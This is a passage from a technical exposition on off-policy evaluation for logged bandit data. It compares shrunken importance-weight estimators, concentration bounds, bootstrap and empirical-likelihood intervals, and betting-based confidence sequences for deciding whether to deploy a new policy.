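Gabbianelli and colleagues shrink the weights by adding a constant $\gamma>0$ to the denominator:

$$\hat v_{\mathrm{IX}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{\pi_b(A_i\mid X_i)+\gamma}\,R_i .$$

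The method is called implicit exploration, because the constant acts rather like mixing some uniformly random choices into the behaviour policy. No weight can exceed $1/\gamma$. Taking the expectation as for the importance-weighted estimate gives the bias exactly:

$$v-\mathbb{E}[\hat v_{\mathrm{IX}}]=\gamma\,C_\gamma,\qquad C_\gamma=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid X)}{\pi_b(a\mid X)+\gamma}\,r(X,a)\Big].$$

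The bias can be small even when the weights have infinite variance. In the earlier example, the behaviour policy takes an action with probability $x$, where $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the action gives a reward of 1 with probability $\tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise. Then $C_\gamma=\tfrac12\ln(1+1/\gamma)$, so at $\gamma=0.01$ the estimate is too low by $\gamma C_\gamma\approx0.023$ on average, against a true value of 0.5.

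The method works less well when there are many actions, because it shrinks a weight according to the behaviour policy's probability alone. Suppose both policies choose evenly among 1,000 actions. Every weight is 1, so no correction is needed, but with $\gamma=0.01$ the method replaces each weight with 0.001/0.011, or 1/11. On average, the estimate is then an eleventh of the true value. Metelli and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms.

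With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value is at least

$$\hat v_{\mathrm{IX}}-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma n}.$$

This margin contains neither a variance nor a largest weight. The shrinking has already dealt with both.

### A lower bound in three lines

Logarithmic smoothing, the method of Sakhi and colleagues, replaces each weighted reward $W_iR_i$ with $\ln(1+\lambda W_iR_i)/\lambda$, where $\lambda>0$ is a constant fixed in advance. Its lower bound follows from Markov's inequality, applied to a product instead of a sum. The records are independent and each weighted reward has expectation $v$, so

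$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n(1+\lambda W_iR_i)\Big]=(1+\lambda v)^n,$$

$$P\Big(\prod_{i=1}^n(1+\lambda W_iR_i)\ge\frac{(1+\lambda v)^n}{\delta}\Big)\le\delta,$$

and solving for $v$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$v\ge\frac1\lambda\bigg[\Big(\delta\prod_{i=1}^n(1+\lambda W_iR_i)\Big)^{1/n}-1\bigg].$$

Since $e^y-1\ge y$, this is at least as high as the simpler expression

$$\hat v_{\mathrm{LS}}-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n},\qquad \hat v_{\mathrm{LS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\ln(1+\lambda W_iR_i)}{\lambda}.$$

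The proof can be read as a statement about gambling. Dividing the product by $(1+\lambda v)^n$ gives the fortune of someone who starts with 1 and plays $n$ fair games. The chance of ending with 20 or more is at most 5%, so a value of $v$ that implies a fortune that large is implausible.

The argument assumes only independence, nonnegative rewards, and an expectation of at most $v$ for each weighted reward. It doesn't need a cap on the weights or an estimate of the variance. It therefore holds even without overlap, as the capped bound does, but it does not cover doubly robust estimates, whose terms can be negative.

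The behaviour policy takes the rare action once in a thousand records, and the action's true value is 0.5. The log has 500 records, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

| Successes in the log | Importance-weighted estimate | Smoothed estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The importance-weighted estimate exceeds the current policy's 0.6 after a single success. The lower bound exceeds 0.6 only after seven successes, which have a probability of about one in a hundred million. Logarithmic smoothing therefore makes deploying the worse policy very unlikely, but the bound is extremely conservative here because the true failure probability is far below 5%.

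The smoothed estimate is a very poor estimate of 0.5, since it averages 0.023. But its standard deviation is about 0.05, compared with 1 for the importance-weighted estimate. Smoothing has replaced nearly all the random error with bias, whose direction is known.

### Choosing the smoothing constant

The bound is valid for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance, but a bad choice of $\lambda$ makes it useless. In the larger log for the rare action, with 200,000 records and 100 successes, the estimate is 0.5 and the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.32.

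| $\lambda$ | Lower bound at $\delta=0.05$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.0022 (that is, $1/\sqrt n$) | 0.26 |
| 0.0002 | 0.38 |
| 0.00001 | −1.0 |

If $\lambda$ is too large, the logarithm removes most of each success. If it is too small, the term $\ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$ takes over. Sakhi and colleagues describe the exchange through the quantity

$$S_\lambda=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{(WR)^2}{1+\lambda WR}\Big].$$

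The downward bias is at most $\lambda S_\lambda$ and the variance is at most $S_\lambda/n$. The variance is also at most $1/(\lambda n)$, so it is finite even when the weights have an infinite second moment, although the smoothed estimate itself has no upper limit.

Setting

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n\,\mathbb{E}[W^2R^2]}}$$

limits the error in both directions to $2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[W^2R^2]\ln(2/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is again the sub-Gaussian rate. For the rare action, this $\lambda$ is about 0.0002. It depends on $\delta$, as the cap did, and on a second moment that the team does not know exactly. Sakhi and colleagues use $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$ in their tests of the bound, which requires no such knowledge. The subtracted term is then $\ln(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$, so going from $\delta=0.05$ to $\delta=0.00005$ makes it 3.3 times as large, where a sub-Gaussian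 margin would grow only 1.8 times.

### Why the logarithm beats a cap

Sakhi and colleagues found the logarithm by starting from a bound instead of an estimator. They proved a family of bounds that hold whenever the method replaces each weighted reward with a value between 0 and that reward, then looked for the replacement that makes each bound tightest.

If the bound uses only the average and the average square of the terms, the best replacement for the weighted reward $WR$ is $\min\{WR,1/\lambda\}$. This caps the weighted reward, as Thomas and colleagues did with weighted returns. Capping only the weight gives the same result when rewards are 0 or 1, but not when a large weight multiplies a small reward. If the bound uses all the moments, the best choice is to leave the weighted reward unchanged, and the logarithm appears in the bound.

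We can compare the methods one record at a time. Write $y=\lambda WR$, and use $\gamma=\lambda/2$ for implicit exploration, so that every method subtracts the same $\ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$. Multiplied by $\lambda n$, the contributions of one record to the lower bound are:

| Method | Contribution | At $y=1$ | At $y=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the weighted reward | $y-y^2/2$ up to $y=1$, then 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
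| Implicit exploration | at most $y/(1+y/2)$ | 0.67 | 1.96 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | $\ln(1+y)$ | 0.69 | 4.62 |

The logarithm is never below implicit exploration or the cap, so for the same $\lambda$ its bound is never lower than theirs. In the rare-action log with 500 records and $\lambda=0.1$, the bound rises above 0 after one success with logarithmic smoothing, two with implicit exploration and six with the cap.

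The "at most" for implicit exploration becomes an equality when the target policy always takes the logged action and the reward is 1. Otherwise, implicit exploration shrinks the weight by more than the weighted reward requires. This explains why Sakhi and colleagues find a wider gap between the two bounds when the target policy is random.

### Pulling weights towards 1

Metelli and colleagues' power-mean estimator averages each weight with 1 instead of cutting it off. Its general form has an exponent $s$ and a mixing constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

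$$W_{\kappa,s}=\big((1-\kappa)W^s+\kappa\big)^{1/s}.$$

With $s=1$ this is an ordinary average, which leaves the tail as heavy as before. Negative exponents make the tail lighter, and the main proposal is the harmonic version, with $s=-1$:

$$W_\kappa=\frac{W}{1-\kappa+\kappa W}.$$

No corrected weight exceeds $1/\kappa$. A weight of 1 does not change, so the estimate is unbiased when the two policies are the same. The correction is also smooth, whereas a cap has a kink at $M$. Smoothness helps when a program improves a policy by following the gradient of its estimated value.

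The bias is at most $\kappa I_2$, and Bernstein's inequality again handles the random error. Choosing $\kappa=\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(nI_2)}$ limits the error in either direction to

$$\frac73\sqrt{\frac{2I_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $n$ is at least $2\ln(1/\delta)/I_2$.

Unlike the methods above, this one can overestimate a new policy's value on average, because it raises weights below 1. Suppose the phone visitors always click A and never B, and the old policy shows them A with probability 0.8 and the new policy with probability 0.2. The new policy's value is 0.2. With $\kappa=0.5$, the weight of A rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and the estimate averages 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A lower bound based on this estimator must therefore subtract a limit on the bias as well as a margin for random error.

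The best $\kappa$ depends on $I_2$, but estimating $I_2$ by averaging the squared weights in the log would reintroduce the heavy tail. Metelli and colleagues instead average the squares of the corrected weights and search for a $\kappa$ that matches the best value implied by the resulting estimate. This doubles the error bound and raises the failure probability to $4\delta$. It also requires a finite third moment of the weights and a very large log. With their suggested setting, the required number of records grows like $(I_2\ln(1/\delta))^7$, which is about 20 billion for $I_2=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, leaving out constants.

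The tuned version did well on far smaller samples in their simulations, but the main example favours it. They drew numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and estimated the average of $100\cos(2\pi y)$ under a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1.9, for which $I_2$ is about 28. These are the average errors over 60 runs with 1,000 draws:

| Estimator | Average absolute error |
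|---|---|
| Importance-weighted | 5.84 |
| Self-normalised | 5.14 |
| Truncated | 4.22 |
| Power mean, $\kappa$ from the formula | 3.52 |
| Power mean, $\kappa$ tuned on the data | 2.06 |

The true average is almost exactly 0 under both distributions, so pulling the weights towards 1 adds practically no bias here, and estimators that do it more appear better. Ignoring the weights altogether would give an average error of about 1.8, lower than any figure in the table. The third moment of the weights is also infinite in this example, so the guarantee for the tuned version does not apply. On logs made from 11 classification datasets, where this coincidence is absent, the power-mean estimator with $\kappa$ from the formula performed about as well as the self-normalised estimate.

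### Rewards with heavy tails

So far, large weighted rewards have come from large weights. They can also come from the rewards, as when a few customers spend enormous sums, or from errors in the logged probabilities. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, propose an estimator for such data. Written with a positive constant $\lambda$, it is

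$$\hat v_{\mathrm{LSE}}=-\frac1\lambda\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\lambda W_iR_i}\Big).$$

When a weighted reward is huge, $e^{-\lambda W_iR_i}$ is almost 0, so increasing the weighted reward further has almost no effect on the estimate. In the rare-action log with 500 records and $\lambda=0.1$, one success with a weighted reward of 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.02. Increasing that weighted reward to a million would leave the estimate at 0.02, but would raise the logarithmically smoothed estimate from 0.09 to 0.23.

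The log-sum-exponential estimator errs downwards, because its large-sample limit is at most $v$ by Jensen's inequality. Each exponential term lies between 0 and 1 however large the rewards are, so applying Hoeffding's inequality to these terms would give a lower bound on $v$ without any limit on the rewards. Behnamnia and colleagues mostly study learning. They assume that the weighted rewards have a finite moment of order $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and prove that the learned policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order $n^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$. This is the usual $1/\sqrt n$ when the second moment is finite ($\varepsilon=1$), and $n^{-1/3}$ when $\varepsilon=0.5$.

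They illustrate the estimator on draws from a Pareto distribution with mean 1 and infinite variance. With 10 draws and $\lambda=0.1$, the mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 1.54 for the ordinary average. The bias, however, stayed at about 0.16 from 10 draws to 10,000, so $\lambda$ has to shrink as the sample grows. (The other errors printed for larger samples are hard to interpret. The estimator's variance should fall about a thousandfold over this range but falls only fourfold in their table, and the figures look like running averages over the sample sizes.)

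Logarithmic smoothing can still give a valid lower bound when rewards are heavy-tailed. Sakhi and colleagues assume bounded rewards, but the three-line proof above does not use the upper limit, so the bound holds for any non-negative rewards with a finite mean.

### A bound for the self-normalised estimate

Bernstein's inequality does not apply to the self-normalised estimate because the estimate's terms share a denominator. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2019), in *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities*, instead consider how much the estimate changes when a fresh draw replaces one record. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of any function of independent records by a sum of the squares of these changes.

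For the self-normalised estimate, the changes are easy to limit. Let $Z$ be the sum of the weights and let $m_k$ be the estimate without record $k$. Adding the record moves the estimate by

$$\frac{W_k}{Z}\,(R_k-m_k).$$

Both $R_k$ and $m_k$ lie between 0 and 1, so a record can move the estimate by no more than its share of the total weight. Replacing it moves the estimate by no more than its own share plus that of its replacement. Kuzborskij and colleagues add up the squares:

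$$V=\sum_{k=1}^n\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{W_k}{Z}+\frac{W_k'}{Z^{(k)}}\Big)^2\;\Big|\;W_1,\dots,W_k,\;X_1,\dots,X_n\Big],$$

where $W_k'$ is the weight of the replacement and $Z^{(k)}$ is the sum after the exchange. The rewards do not appear, so a computer can approximate $V$ by repeatedly drawing new actions from the behaviour policy for the contexts in the log. Write $U$ for the expectation of $V$ given the contexts. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

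$$v\ge B\,(\hat v_{\mathrm{SN}}-\varepsilon)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{2(V+U)\Big(\ln(2/\delta)+\tfrac12\ln\big(1+V/U\big)\Big)},$$

with 0 in place of the bracket if it is negative. The last term of the bound accounts for the contexts being a random sample. The factor $B$, between 0 and 1, corrects the bias. It comes from comparing $n$ with the smallest sum that remains after removing one weight, and the same simulation provides it.

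The team has no cap or smoothing constant to choose, which was a main reason for developing the method, but the bound is wide. If the two policies are the same, $V$ and $U$ are both $4/n$, and with 10,000 records and $\delta=0.05$ the total margin is about 0.094, compared with 0.012 from Hoeffding's inequality on the same log.

The theorem assumes that in every context exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. This fits classification with a hidden correct label, but not a visitor who might click either of two advertisements. The proof uses the assumption to bound the average of the self-normalised estimate, but that step appears to work without it. For any action, dropping its own weight from the denominator can only raise the fraction, and what remains adds up to the target policy's average reward in that context, however many actions earn a reward.

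A more serious problem arises when the target policy never takes some of the logged actions. There is then a tiny but positive chance that every weight in a log is 0. This makes the expectation behind $B$ infinite, so $B$ is 0 and the bound as stated is never above 0. A simulation would almost never draw such a log, so it would give an ordinary value of $B$ that the theorem does not justify. The problem disappears if the target policy gives every action some positive probability.

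The 2019 version by Kuzborskij and Szepesvári avoids this by using the light lower tail of the weights. The sum of the weights rarely falls far below $n$, for the same reason that underestimates are rare. But that version does not handle contexts, and it is looser. For the rare action, its lower bound would need at least about 26,000 records to rise above 0.

### The methods side by side

In the table, $L$ stands for $\ln(1/\delta)$, and constant factors are left out of the error and tuning columns.

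| Estimator | Bias | Size of the error | Main assumptions | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted | none | $\sqrt{I_2/(\delta n)}$ | finite $I_2$ | none |
| Truncated | downwards, at most $I_2/M$ | $\sqrt{I_2L/n}$ | finite $I_2$, rewards from 0 to 1 | $M=\sqrt{nI_2/L}$ |
| Implicit exploration | downwards, exactly $\gamma C_\gamma$ | $(1+C_\gamma)\sqrt{L/n}$ | rewards from 0 to 1 | $\gamma=\sqrt{L/n}$ |
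| Logarithmic smoothing | downwards, at most $\lambda S_\lambda$ | $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[W^2R^2]L/n}$ | non-negative rewards; finite $\mathbb{E}[W^2R^2]$ for the rate | $\lambda=\sqrt{L/(n\mathbb{E}[W^2R^2])}$ |
| Power mean (harmonic) | either way, at most $\kappa I_2$ | $\sqrt{I_2L/n}$ | finite $I_2$, bounded rewards, enough records | $\kappa=\sqrt{L/(nI_2)}$ |
| Log-sum-exponential | downwards | $n^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$ for a learned policy | finite moment of $WR$ of order $1+\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$, shrinking as $n$ grows |
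| Self-normalised, with the Efron–Stein bound | either way, corrected by $B$ | no guaranteed rate | one rewarded action per context | none |

### How tight the bounds are on test data

Sakhi and colleagues compared five of these bounds on logs made from classification datasets, again with labels as actions. In the first test, on the "kropt" dataset, choosing the correct label earned a reward with probability 0.8, and choosing any other label earned one with probability 0.2. The target policy almost always chose the correct label. The faulty behaviour policy preferred a particular wrong label, for some correct labels, by a factor of about 55.

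Each figure is the gap between the true value, which is known, and the lower bound, as a fraction of the true value. A figure of 1 means the bound is 0, and 0.1 means the bound is 90% of the true value. The last three columns use $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$.

| Records | Self-normalised, Efron–Stein | Truncated, empirical Bernstein | Implicit exploration | Cap on the weighted reward | Logarithmic smoothing |
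|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.364 | 0.362 |
| 1,024 | 0.794 | 0.554 | 0.226 | 0.240 | 0.213 |
| 4,096 | 0.472 | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| 16,384 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.035 |

Logarithmic smoothing with 4,096 records gives a tighter bound than truncation and empirical Bernstein with 16,384, so the choice of bound matters more than a fourfold increase in data. Logarithmic smoothing's advantage over implicit exploration is much smaller, between 3% and 15% of the fraction missed in these rows. The theory already guarantees that advantage, so the test only shows how large it is.

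The second test covered 495 combinations of 11 datasets, three behaviour policies, three noise levels and five target policies. Logarithmic smoothing again gave the tightest bounds overall, while implicit exploration and the cap on the weighted reward were close to each other. The weights in these tests are fairly moderate (with ten labels, the largest in the first test would be about 64), so the results are weak evidence about logs in which a single record can have a weight in the thousands.

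## How cautious are these bounds, and are approximate intervals a better choice?

If a team allows its bounds to fail 5% of the time and they almost never do, the bounds are too cautious. The team then collects more records than necessary before it deploys a good policy, or never deploys it.

Empirical Bernstein bounds are cautious even in ideal conditions. In a very large log, the term that contains the largest weighted reward becomes negligible, and the margin is $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}$ standard errors, or 2.72 at $\delta=0.05$. The estimate is then close to normal, so it exceeds its mean by more than 2.72 standard errors only about 0.33% of the time. The bound therefore fails about a fifteenth as often as the team allowed. With a margin of 1.64 standard errors, the bound would fail at the allowed rate of 5%, and the team would need 2.7 times fewer records to reach a given margin.

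### Three approximate intervals

Student's t gives the simplest alternative. Write $\bar X$ and $\hat\sigma$ for the average and standard deviation of the weighted rewards. The lower limit is

$$\bar X-t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is a quantile of the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. It would be exact if the weighted rewards were normal.

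The bootstrap replaces the normal curve with a simulation. A computer draws $n$ records from the log with replacement, averages them, repeats this some 2,000 times and sorts the averages. The simplest lower limit is the 5th percentile of these averages. The bias-corrected and accelerated version shifts the percentile to

$$\Phi\Big(z_0-\frac{z_{1-\delta}-z_0}{1+a\,(z_{1-\delta}-z_0)}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $z_{1-\delta}$ is its quantile, 1.64 at $\delta=0.05$. The number $z_0$ depends on how many of the simulated averages fall below $\bar X$, and $a$ measures skewness by leaving out one record at a time.

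*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) reviews empirical likelihood for logged policies, a method that works with distributions instead of averages. For each candidate value $v$, the method considers every distribution of weights and rewards that has that value and in which the weights average 1, and finds the one that makes the log most probable. It then divides this probability by the highest one possible at any value, and the interval keeps every candidate whose ratio is not too small. For a one-sided 95% limit, the cut-off is about 0.26. This cut-off comes from a chi-squared distribution, which describes the ratio correctly only as $n$ grows without limit.

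### The gamma test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, compared three of these methods on a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a known mean of 100. They drew between 20 and 2,000 samples, computed a 95% lower bound, and repeated this 100,000 times.

The concentration bound, which applies the empirical Bernstein inequality to capped samples, was not false in any trial. The t-based bound's error rate was too low with small samples but approached 5% as the sample grew. The bias-corrected bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes.

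Error rates do not show what the caution costs. The formulas give these typical lower bounds, assuming the best possible cap for the concentration bound:

| Samples | Student's t | Capping and empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73 | 14 |
| 200 | 92 | 74 |
| 2,000 | 97 | 94 |

Student's t would reach 94 with about 340 samples, so here the guarantee costs nearly six times as much data.

Thomas and colleagues chose this gamma distribution because they considered its upper tail similar to that of importance-weighted returns, but the resemblance is loose. Its skewness (the third central moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation) is 1.4, compared with about 45 for the weighted reward of the rare action that the behaviour policy takes once in a thousand records.

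The bootstrap is no longer accurate in that case. In a log of 500 records, its lower bound generally stays at 0 until the rare action has succeeded four times, which happens in fewer than one log in a thousand. The bound therefore fails far less often than the 5% of logs that $\delta=0.05$ allows, which makes it as cautious as the bounds it was meant to replace.

### Why skewness protects one limit and ruins the other

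With right-skewed data, the sample average and the sample standard deviation tend to rise and fall together. The covariance between the average and the sample variance is the third central moment divided by $n$, which is positive for such data. An average that is too high usually comes from a few very large values, which also inflate the standard deviation, so the margin grows when the lower limit is at risk of exceeding the true mean. An average that is too low comes from a sample that lacks large values, so the standard deviation is also too small and the upper limit ends up too low.

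The next term in the central limit theorem's expansion gives the size of the effect. Let $\gamma$ be the skewness, $z=z_{1-\delta}$, and $\varphi$ the normal density. The lower limit is false with probability of about

$$\delta-\frac{\gamma\,(2z^2+1)\,\varphi(z)}{6\sqrt n},$$

and for the upper limit the minus becomes a plus. For 200 gamma samples, the lower limit fails about 4% of the time and the upper limit about 6%. With 20 samples the approximation is rougher and needs a further term, which gives about 2% and 9%.

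The best argument for using Student's t on logged data is that importance-weighted rewards are usually right-skewed, which tends to make its lower bounds conservative. Thomas and colleagues warn that this is only a tendency, and that the error rate can exceed $\delta$.

Here is a simple case where it does. Suppose the two policies are the same, so every weight is 1, and 99% of visits earn a reward of 1, which makes the rewards left-skewed. In 37% of logs with 100 visits, every reward is 1, so the standard deviation is 0 and all bootstrap samples are identical. Both methods then report a lower bound of 1, which is too high. Empirical likelihood gives a correct bound of 0.987 for the same log because it allows for outcomes that the log does not contain.

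Doubly robust estimates can also be left-skewed. If the reward for an action with a large weight is much lower than the model predicted, the correction is a large negative number.

As in the complaints example, the team can sometimes choose the direction of the skew. If it reverses the reward before weighting, it needs a lower limit instead of an upper one, and the skew from the large weights then makes that limit more cautious.

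### Errors at small failure probabilities

Kuzborskij and colleagues measured how often such bounds fail on simulated logs. Each log had 10,000 records, but the policies differed enough to reduce the effective sample size to 655. They drew 100 new logs for each value of $\delta$ and computed five lower bounds. Four had finite-sample guarantees: their own Efron–Stein bound, a Chebyshev bound for the self-normalised estimate, and empirical Bernstein bounds for importance-weighted and doubly robust estimates with shrunken weights. The fifth came from empirical likelihood.

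The four finite-sample bounds were never false at any $\delta$. The empirical-likelihood bound was very close to the true value on average, but it varied a lot between logs and was false more often than allowed when $\delta$ was small.

A hundred runs without an error are enough to show that the finite-sample bounds were too cautious at $\delta=0.05$, because a bound that failed with probability exactly 0.05 would produce that result only 0.6% of the time. At $\delta=0.01$ the same result would be unsurprising, with a probability of 37%. The excess errors of empirical likelihood are also hard to measure with so few runs when $\delta$ is this small. But the comparison was lenient, because the team used the lower end of a two-sided interval, which should fail with probability of only about $\delta/2$.

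Approximations are least accurate at small failure probabilities. For 200 gamma samples, the t-based upper limit fails about a fifth more often than it should at $\delta=0.05$, but two to three times as often as it should at $\delta=0.001$. A normal curve can fit the middle of a distribution well and still be badly wrong about events that happen once in a thousand logs. A team that bounds each of a thousand candidates at $\delta=0.00005$ relies on the far tail of the curve, where it has the least reason to trust the approximation.

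### How wealth in a fair game becomes a bound

Betting-based bounds keep the finite-sample guarantee but waste less of the data. They generalise the game behind logarithmic smoothing, in which a large fortune makes a candidate value $\nu$ implausible. The gambler again starts with a fortune of 1. Before each record she stakes a fraction $b_i$ of her fortune, and the stake comes back multiplied by $W_iR_i/\nu$. After $n$ records her fortune is

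$$F_n(\nu)=\prod_{i=1}^n\Big(1-b_i+b_i\,\frac{W_iR_i}{\nu}\Big).$$

If the true value is $\nu$, each bet breaks even on average. If it is higher, she can expect to profit. The lower bound is the point below which every $\nu$ would have made her fortune reach $1/\delta$.

The six-record log at the start has weighted clicks of 0, 0, 4, 0, 0.5 and 0. Suppose the gambler always stakes 20% and bets against $\nu=0.04$:

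| Record | Weighted click | Fortune multiplied by | Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 4 | 20.8 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 35.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.8 | 28.1 |

Her fortune exceeds 20, so the team can reject 0.04 at $\delta=0.05$. Repeating the calculation for other candidates gives a lower bound of 0.049 after all six records.

The product form of the logarithmic-smoothing bound comes from staking the same fraction $\lambda\nu/(1+\lambda\nu)$ on every record. The gambler may instead change her stake as she learns, provided she sets each stake before seeing the record it applies to.

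### Why the bound holds at every sample size

Ordinary confidence intervals hold at a sample size fixed in advance. If a team finds its first interval inconclusive, collects more data and computes another, it has a second chance of being wrong. With a normal 95% interval for an average, five equally spaced looks raise the chance of at least one error to about 14%. Someone who kept looking forever would be certain to make an error eventually, because the average will at some point stray more than any fixed number of standard errors from the true mean, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

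A gambler in a fair game cannot change her average fortune by choosing when to stop. Suppose $\nu$ is the true value and she stops as soon as her fortune reaches $1/\delta$. Her average fortune at any later time is still 1. If she has stopped by then with probability $p$, that average is at least $p/\delta$, so $p$ is at most $\delta$. The probability that her fortune ever reaches $1/\delta$, at any sample size, is therefore at most $\delta$, which is Ville's inequality.

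The bounds computed after each record therefore form a confidence sequence, meaning that they all hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. The team can check the bound after each record, stop at any time, and keep the highest bound so far. In the six-record log, the bound fell from 0.056 after the fifth record to 0.049 after the sixth, so the team may keep 0.056.

Karampatziakis and colleagues use such a sequence for what they call gated deployment. The current policy keeps running while a computer updates a lower bound on the candidate's value minus the current policy's, and the candidate goes live once that bound rises above 0. In a test built from images of handwritten digits, the candidate was better by about 0.17. The method needed 657 records, averaged over five runs, to establish that the candidate was better at $\delta=0.01$. A live experiment needed 440, half of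 them under the candidate policy. The off-policy method needed more records, but it would have exposed no users to the candidate if the candidate had been worse.

The stakes may depend on past records. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proves that the guarantee also holds when the behaviour policy learns during logging, as long as the log records its current probabilities. The paper's betting sequence requires the target policy's value to stay constant. In a simulation where the value changed abruptly after 1,000 records, this sequence no longer contained the true running average. The paper provides a different sequence for that average.

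### Where the extra tightness comes from

Chernoff's argument needs an upper limit on $\mathbb{E}[e^{sY}]$, and any slack in that limit makes the bound looser. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* explains that betting avoids this slack because the gambler's expected fortune is exactly 1 when $\nu$ is the true value. The betting bound also doesn't involve the largest possible weight, because a weighted reward is never negative and so the gambler can lose no more than her stake on each record.

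Betting also shows why guaranteed bounds are more cautious than those from empirical likelihood. Karampatziakis and colleagues noticed that empirical likelihood computes the logarithm of the fortune from the best fixed bets, chosen with hindsight. Hindsight makes this fortune too large for Ville's inequality, so a finite-sample bound must either use bets chosen without hindsight or include a correction for it.

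In *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025) correct for hindsight by dividing the best fortune in hindsight by $\sqrt{\pi(n+1)}$. The result never exceeds the fortune of a gambler who spreads her money over all fixed stakes at the start, a strategy from finance called the universal portfolio. Because this strategy uses no hindsight, the bound is valid. It also requires no tuning.

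The comparison is easy to compute for the log with 200,000 records and 100 successes of the rare action, where the estimate is 0.5. The empirical likelihood calculation leaves out the condition that the weights average 1, so that all three rows use the same bets.

| Method, at $\delta=0.05$ | Fortune needed to reject a candidate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood, approximate | 3.9 | 0.42 |
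| Best fixed stake, if the team had guessed it in advance | 20 | 0.39 |
| Best fixed stake in hindsight, with the charge | about 15,900 | 0.31 |

Student's t also gives 0.42. The guarantee by itself lowers the bound by only 0.03, and not knowing the right stake lowers it by another 0.08. Empirical Bernstein gives 0.32, slightly above the last row, so betting is not tighter on every log. But unlike betting, empirical Bernstein requires the largest possible weight as an input.

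Waudby-Smith and colleagues let the gambler adjust her stake as she sees more data. For a log of known size $n$, they suggest a stake roughly proportional to $\nu/(\hat\sigma\sqrt n)$, where $\hat\sigma$ estimates the spread of the weighted rewards from a starting guess and the rewards seen so far. They then keep the highest bound reached at any point. In their simulations, these 90% intervals were clearly tighter than those from *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, though they say the comparison was not comprehensive.

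The rule can go badly wrong with very skewed data. In the log of the rare action, the first 2,000 or so records are typically all zeros. If the starting guess for the variance is 1/4, the observed spread looks tiny, and the gambler stakes far too much and loses nearly everything before the first success. If that success comes at record 2,000 and the others are evenly spaced, the final bound is still valid but only about 0.04. A starting guess based on the known weights would prevent most of the loss.

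Ryu and colleagues can rule out such a collapse. They prove that with probability at least $1-2\delta$, their bound falls short of the true value by at most

$$\max\Big\{\sqrt{\frac{48\,\sigma^2F}{n}},\ \frac{12\,vF}{n}\Big\},\qquad F=\ln\frac{\sqrt{\pi(n+1)}}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma^2=\mathrm{Var}(WR)$. They describe this as the first such guarantee for non-negative variables without an upper limit. The constants are generous: for the log of the rare action, the formula allows a shortfall of 1.2, while the actual shortfall is 0.19. The value of the result lies in the rate, which depends on the variance and not on the largest weight.

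Unlike logarithmic smoothing, betting can also use a reward model, but a large negative term in a doubly robust estimate could bankrupt the gambler. Waudby-Smith and colleagues limit how much the model's prediction can subtract, so that no term falls below $-k$, and lower the maximum stake accordingly. A larger $k$ gives tighter bounds in large logs if the model predicts well, but looser bounds in small logs.

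### How cautious betting still is

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested their confidence sequences on 1,000 simulated logs of 100,000 records each, with weights of up to 100. Their main method places a second bet on the fact that weights average 1, which requires knowing the largest weight. Its coverage fell towards 95% as the logs grew, so it used nearly all of its permitted 5% error rate. A simpler version without the second bet remained too cautious.

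Ville's inequality explains why a confidence sequence's error rate can come so close to 5%. If the gambler's fortune eventually either reaches 20 or falls almost to zero, and never jumps far beyond 20, the chance of reaching 20 must be close to 5%. But that 5% covers errors at every sample size, so a team that looks only once has a chance of error that is only a small part of it.

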